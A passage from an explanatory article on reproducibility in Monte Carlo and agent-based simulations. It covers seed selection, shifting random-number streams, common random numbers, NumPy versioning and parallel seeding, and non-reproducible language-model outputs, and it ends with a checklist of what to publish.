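An analyst who wanted a striking result could have reported only seed 77, which showed more than twice the effect of seed 42. Choosing a seed this way is harder with a large ensemble. Suppose the true share is 49% and someone hopes to report a majority. If they try 20 seeds with 10,000 draws each, there is a 37% chance that at least one gives more than 50%. With 200,000 draws each, the chance is practically zero.

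The simplest protection is to choose the seed before the first run and keep it. An analyst is also less likely to have searched for a conventional seed such as 42, or one that looks like a date, as Eslamimehr's does. But NumPy's *Bit generators* advises against small seeds for general use and recommends drawing from a larger set for published results. If everyone uses the same few seeds, most of the generator's possible starting states go unused. An analyst can address both concerns by generating one long random seed, recording it before the first run, and reporting results for several others.

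### When the same seed gives different draws

Many simulations take all their random numbers from a single sequence, so one extra draw shifts every later draw to the next number in the sequence. Suppose three firms use the toy generator's numbers in order, and a firm has an AI failure if its number is below 0.1. Without insurance, firms A, B and C get 0.375, 0.0625 and 0.5, so B has a failure. With insurance, A still gets 0.375 but uses the second number to choose a policy. B then gets 0.5 and C gets 0.6875, so no firm has a failure. Anyone comparing the two runs would wrongly conclude that insurance had prevented B's failure.

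According to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), most agent-based simulations in epidemiology use one central sequence of random numbers. The average difference over many seeds can still be right, but it takes more runs to measure, and accounts of what happened to an individual firm or patient can be false.

In *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) propose tying each random number to the event that needs it. Their method uses a counter-based generator, which can compute the number at any position without stepping through the earlier ones. The event, such as "firm B, day 12, AI failure", determines the position, so firm B gets the same number whether or not firm A buys insurance. Yuan and colleagues similarly compute random numbers from the seed, the firm, the time and the type of decision or shock.

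Eslamimehr's published algorithm seems vulnerable to the shifting problem. It restarts the event sequence from the same seed for each response, but a slower response leaves more time for outages and so uses more random numbers. Later outages no longer match between responses. This should matter little for the mobile operator, because random events cause only 1.4% of the variance in its losses, but it could matter more for the bank, where they cause 25.4%.

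A software update can change the draws even when the seed is fixed. NumPy's *Compatibility policy* guarantees the same sequence only for the same generator, seed and series of calls, on the same build of the library, in the same environment and on the same machine. New releases may change the sequence to add features or run faster. Drawing five numbers in one call may give different values from drawing one number in each of five calls. Correlated inputs need particular care because the function that draws from a multivariate normal distribution depends on a separate linear algebra library, and a different version of that library can produce completely different but equally valid draws.

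NumPy used to have a policy, dating from 2008, of keeping the random sequence for a given seed the same across versions. Kern (2018), in *NEP 19 — Random number generator policy*, argued for dropping it because it blocked improvements and had never guaranteed identical results, since the other calculations a program does with those random numbers could still change between versions. Kern advises anyone who needs identical results to use exactly the same versions of all their software, possibly including the operating system. If someone can't do that, the new results should still agree with the old ones to within the sampling error. A larger difference suggests a bug.

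Another mistake occurs in parallel runs, where programmers often seed each processor with the main seed plus the processor's number. If an ensemble is split between ten processors, a main seed of 100 gives the seeds 100 to 109. Checking the result with a main seed of 101 then gives 101 to 110, so nine-tenths of the draws are repeated. The two results would agree about three times as closely as independent ones, which would make the ensemble look more accurate than it is. NumPy's guide recommends either passing the processor's number and the main seed as a list, which the library scrambles together, or letting the library generate the separate seeds.

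A fixed seed may not make a language model's output reproducible. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, Soleimani (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna to write recession scenarios for seven countries, then calculated how much worse than usual an investor's losses would be in each. Soleimani sent a seed of 42 with every request, but the model always picks its words partly at random, and the provider doesn't guarantee that a seed will reproduce them. A second run with identical settings gave different scenarios, but average losses relative to normal times differed by at most 0.007. Soleimani therefore claims that only the aggregate results are reproducible.

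Yuan and colleagues had more control because they ran an open model on their own hardware. They fixed the exact version of Qwen3-8B and set it to always pick the most likely next word. Processing several requests together can still cause small numerical differences, so they also saved every raw response. Readers can use the saved responses to replay the published runs exactly, but a new input value can lead to questions the model hasn't answered yet.

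### What to publish

A reader needs the following to repeat an ensemble and judge its precision:

- The code, with the saved responses of any language model it calls.
- Every seed, what each one controls, and how the analyst chose it.
- The versions of the programming language, the libraries and any AI model.
- The number of draws, and for a stochastic simulation the number of seeds at each setting.
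- The sampling error of each main result, calculated from paired differences where the analyst reused draws.
- The central value and distribution of every input, and the result of the run at the central values.

That last result doesn't depend on a seed in a model without random events, so a reader can check it years later, after the generators have changed. It also shows how far the ensemble differs from a simple calculation. Eslamimehr's central run gives the bank a loss of $359.1 million, 23% below the ensemble's mean. For the airline, waiting for the court order to end is the best response in the central run but has the highest expected loss of the four responses in the ensemble.

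A reader who disputes an assumption can use the code and distributions to run a conditional ensemble for it. Eslamimehr's program allows this for any parameter and computes its full set of results in 97 seconds.
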